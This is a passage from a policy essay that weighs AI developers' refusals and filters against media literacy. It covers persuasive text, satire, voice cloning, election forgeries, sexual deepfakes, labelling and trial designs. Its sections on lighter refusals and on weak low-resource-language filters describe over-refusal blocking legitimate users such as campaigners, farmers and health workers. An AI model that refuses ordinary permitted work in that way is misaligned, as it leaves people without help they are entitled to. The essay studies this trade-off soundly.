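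The same simulation suggests that platforms could reduce the need for a filter more than lessons could. Removing a false story entirely within 30 minutes cut engagement by 94%, and removing it after four hours cut engagement by 56%. Complete removal is unrealistic, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues also simulated a combination of modest measures: slowing and removing a small share of stories, banning some repeat offenders and prompting users to share more carefully. Together, these cut engagement by 53%. If harm fell as much as engagement, dropping the safeguard would add about 10 points of harm instead of 21. But the simulation used Twitter posts from the 2020 American election, and none of these measures would work in a private WhatsApp group. They also depend on platforms acting, which platforms often failed to do in the Irish election.

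Finally, the calculation leaves out any harm literacy does by making people doubt true news. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, built a simple model in which 5% of news is misinformation, and people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. They found that raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point improved the overall balance as much as ending all belief in misinformation. Their starting figures imply that it would take about 1.6 points, but by either figure, a small drop in acceptance of reliable news could cancel out a large drop in belief in misinformation.

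If a course reduced acceptance of misinformation by 15%, from 30% to 25.5%, a drop of only a quarter of a percentage point in acceptance of reliable news would cancel the benefit. Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring ignores the possibility that a single falsehood could do extraordinary damage.

### Where developers could refuse less

Anderljung and Hazell (2023) argue in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that restricting what an AI system can do makes sense when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and developers can target the restriction narrowly. Otherwise, the restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. Under these criteria, restrictions are justified for some harms but not others.

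**Ordinary persuasive text.** The case for lighter refusals is strongest here. An open-weight model can write a one-sided essay or a political message, so displacement may be close to complete. If d is 0.95, safeguards remove only 2.1% of the harm, while campaigners, students and translators lose a useful tool. Literacy adds only a little to this case. Developers should keep monitoring accounts, because this can catch a propaganda operation without refusing everyone else. Lighter refusals would save influence operations the trouble of switching tools, which is a reason to keep refusing requests that openly describe a deceptive campaign.

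**Obvious satire.** If few viewers could mistake a clip for a real one, it causes little harm, and even modest training could be enough to justify allowing it. Developers can reduce the risk further by marking the clip. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) summarises the EU's code on marking AI content, which allows evidently satirical deepfakes a form of disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. But people can cut a clip out of a comedy programme and post it without its context, so realistic footage needs a mark inside the picture or sound.

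A model often cannot tell a scam email from marketing, so strict refusals block many legitimate requests and stop few scams. Teaching people to call back on a known number, combined with fraud checks by banks, could justify lighter rules for such text. But scammers can look for people who have never had the lesson, and a national average of its effect is a poor measure of how well those people are protected. Voice cloning is different because a developer can check whether the speaker agreed. When OpenAI previewed its voice-cloning tool in 2024, it required partners to have the speaker's explicit consent and proposed a list of prominent voices that no one could clone. Such checks can prevent impersonation without blocking people who use their own voice.

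**Forged news and voting information.** Models should remain strict about refusing requests for realistic imitations of broadcasters or election officials, especially near a vote. These imitations exploit the sources that trained viewers would consult, and a correction may come after the polls close. Satirists would lose some realistic material, but they could often make the same joke with a cartoon or a fictional newsreader.

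**Sexual images of real people.** Media literacy doesn't justify weaker safeguards here, because most of the harm remains even when everyone knows the image is fake. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, argues in *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) that such images have to be tackled when people create them, because they are hard to contain once they spread. It notes that India gives platforms two hours to remove intimate images but in practice places its duties on platforms rather than on model developers.

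WITNESS warns that automated systems on platforms cannot reliably recognise intimate content or determine consent, and that their biases could hurt marginalised groups. A developer can partly avoid this problem by refusing to undress any identifiable person in an uploaded photograph, though some consenting adults would lose a use they value. Offenders can also turn to open-weight tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) concluded that open models add considerable risk for sexual deepfakes and that defences seem hard to build. This is a reason to add criminal penalties and fast removal to refusals, not to replace refusals with public lessons.

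Loosening rules for countries with good media education is flawed because the developer sees the forger's location, but the lessons protect the audience, who may live elsewhere. Someone in such a country could make a forged bulletin for a village abroad. Looser rules are safer when both the language and the subject show that most of the audience has had the training.

### Filters in the languages of people with little schooling

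People who can't read a tip sheet depend more on safeguards, so developers should test refusals and filters in their languages before claiming to protect them. If a filter blocked 70% of harmful requests in English but only 35% in Hausa, safeguards would remove 21% of the harm for English speakers and 10.5% for Hausa speakers. Hausa-speaking villages without a literacy course would have no other defence to make up the difference.

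*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that rural users took to images and video more easily than to typed questions. Speech recognition and translation exist for some of their languages but often work too poorly to support a service, especially for languages with few digital resources or no standard script. Developers should therefore put most effort into filters that check finished pictures, faces and voices.

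A weak filter can also block legitimate requests. One trained on a few hundred Hausa examples may refuse farmers and health workers who have few other tools. Native speakers should therefore test both legitimate and harmful requests, and the developer should publish both error rates for each language. Smaller companies may struggle to pay for this, but large ones could share their test sets.

Mohamed asks for detection software that works in languages with few digital resources and that local fact-checkers can use. He also suggests that Sudanese people with little experience of AI may overestimate what it can do and so doubt real recordings.

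### Marks that people can understand without reading

People need to be able to read to understand most visible marks. China's labelling standard, which took effect in September 2025, requires written labels on AI-generated images and video. According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the letters must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shorter side, and in a video they must stay on screen for at least two seconds. The EU offers an icon, but CADE Project's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that people in the European Commission's tests recognised it better when it came with a written label.

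Audible labels are more promising. In China, AI-generated audio must carry either a spoken label or the rhythm "short long short short", which is Morse code for "AI". Neither requires reading, but people have to learn the rhythm to recognise it, while anyone who speaks the language can understand a spoken label. India already requires AI-generated audio to open with a disclosure, according to Mondaq's *India's 2026 IT Rules on Synthetic Media*.

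Developers could add a short spoken notice, in the language of the clip, to realistic audio and video of real people. This would also help blind users. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) found that none of its blind and low-vision participants interacted with the single-line labels that platforms put on AI content, while five sighted participants did. Forgers can cut a notice from the start of a clip, so developers should repeat it throughout. Repeated notices would spoil many honest films, which is a reason to limit them to clips that people could mistake for news or private recordings.

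Platforms also have to preserve the marks. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded AI-generated content with standard provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which labelled 61% of the uploads. Among posts on sensitive subjects such as elections, only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified had a platform label. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite research in which labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI content without one. Lessons that teach people to look for labels therefore also have to teach them that unlabelled content may be AI-generated.

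A label may not make a message less persuasive, even if everyone notices it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages labelled as written by an AI model were about as persuasive as those labelled as written by a human policy expert and those with no label. A label may do more against a forged recording, which offers evidence rather than an argument. But labels alone can't justify looser rules on political persuasion.

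### Releasing tools after giving notice

Safeguards can also give people time to learn. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the first advanced model with a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She is writing about hacking and biological weapons, but the reasoning also applies to voice and video cloning. The cost of reproducing a given ability falls quickly, so displacement rises as other tools catch up. In the calculation, raising displacement from 50% to 80% cuts the safeguard's share from 21% to 8.4%. A safeguard is therefore most useful in its first months, when the public has had the least time to prepare.

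OpenAI gave this kind of notice with Voice Engine, a tool that could clone a voice from a 15-second sample. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company previewed the tool without releasing it widely, urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers, and called for public education about deceptive AI content.

A few months' notice leaves time for a broadcast warning, but not for a course as long as Bihar's. *IPSR Model* (2025), which simulates how people forget prebunking, recommends prebunking shortly before events such as elections. A developer could therefore avoid launching realistic imitation features in the weeks before a major vote, and pay for warnings when it does launch them.

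One objection to delay is that an election is always near somewhere in the world, and a rival may release a similar tool anyway. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. Delay also hurts people who read little. OpenAI's partners were using Voice Engine to read aloud to non-readers and to give health workers feedback in Swahili and Sheng, an informal language common in Kenya. Developers can allow such uses first and hold back only the ability to imitate people without their consent.

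### What to measure before relaxing a rule

A developer should first find out what the looser filter would let through. It can run that filter alongside the existing one without acting on its decisions, and have reviewers read the requests that only the looser filter would allow. If 95 in 100 come from comedians and teachers, the existing filter is probably too strict. The test exposes nobody to new fakes, but it can't show what forgers would try once they noticed the change. Reviewers would also need strict limits on what they could see about users.

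The next step is to estimate how much harm the looser rule adds beyond what forgers can already do with other tools, given existing defences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* recommends this comparison. It requires an estimate of displacement, which a country-by-country rollout could supply. OpenAI could have introduced its cartoon rule this way. No company can by itself count the fakes made with rival tools, so platforms and fact-checkers would have to share data.

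If the developer wants to rely on literacy, it should test the people most likely to suffer the harm, using clips from its own tool. Some should have had the lesson months earlier and others not at all. They should hear the clips in their own language, mixed with genuine ones, without being told beforehand that the study is about fakes, and the researchers should explain everything afterwards. Literacy can justify dropping the safeguard only if the share of harm it removes exceeds 1 − K ÷ (H × safeguard share). For the filter that costs €90,000 and prevents €100,000 of harm, that threshold is 10%.

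Such trials can still miss rare disasters. If a looser rule led to one serious election forgery in every 50 countries, there would be about an 82% chance that none occurred in a ten-country trial. For forged election news, a trial without a serious forgery is therefore poor evidence that the rule is safe, and developers should give more weight to how much harm the worst allowed clip could do. They should not run live trials for sexual images of real people. Outside auditors should check the results in every case, because a company that wants fewer refusals has an incentive to conclude that they are unnecessary.
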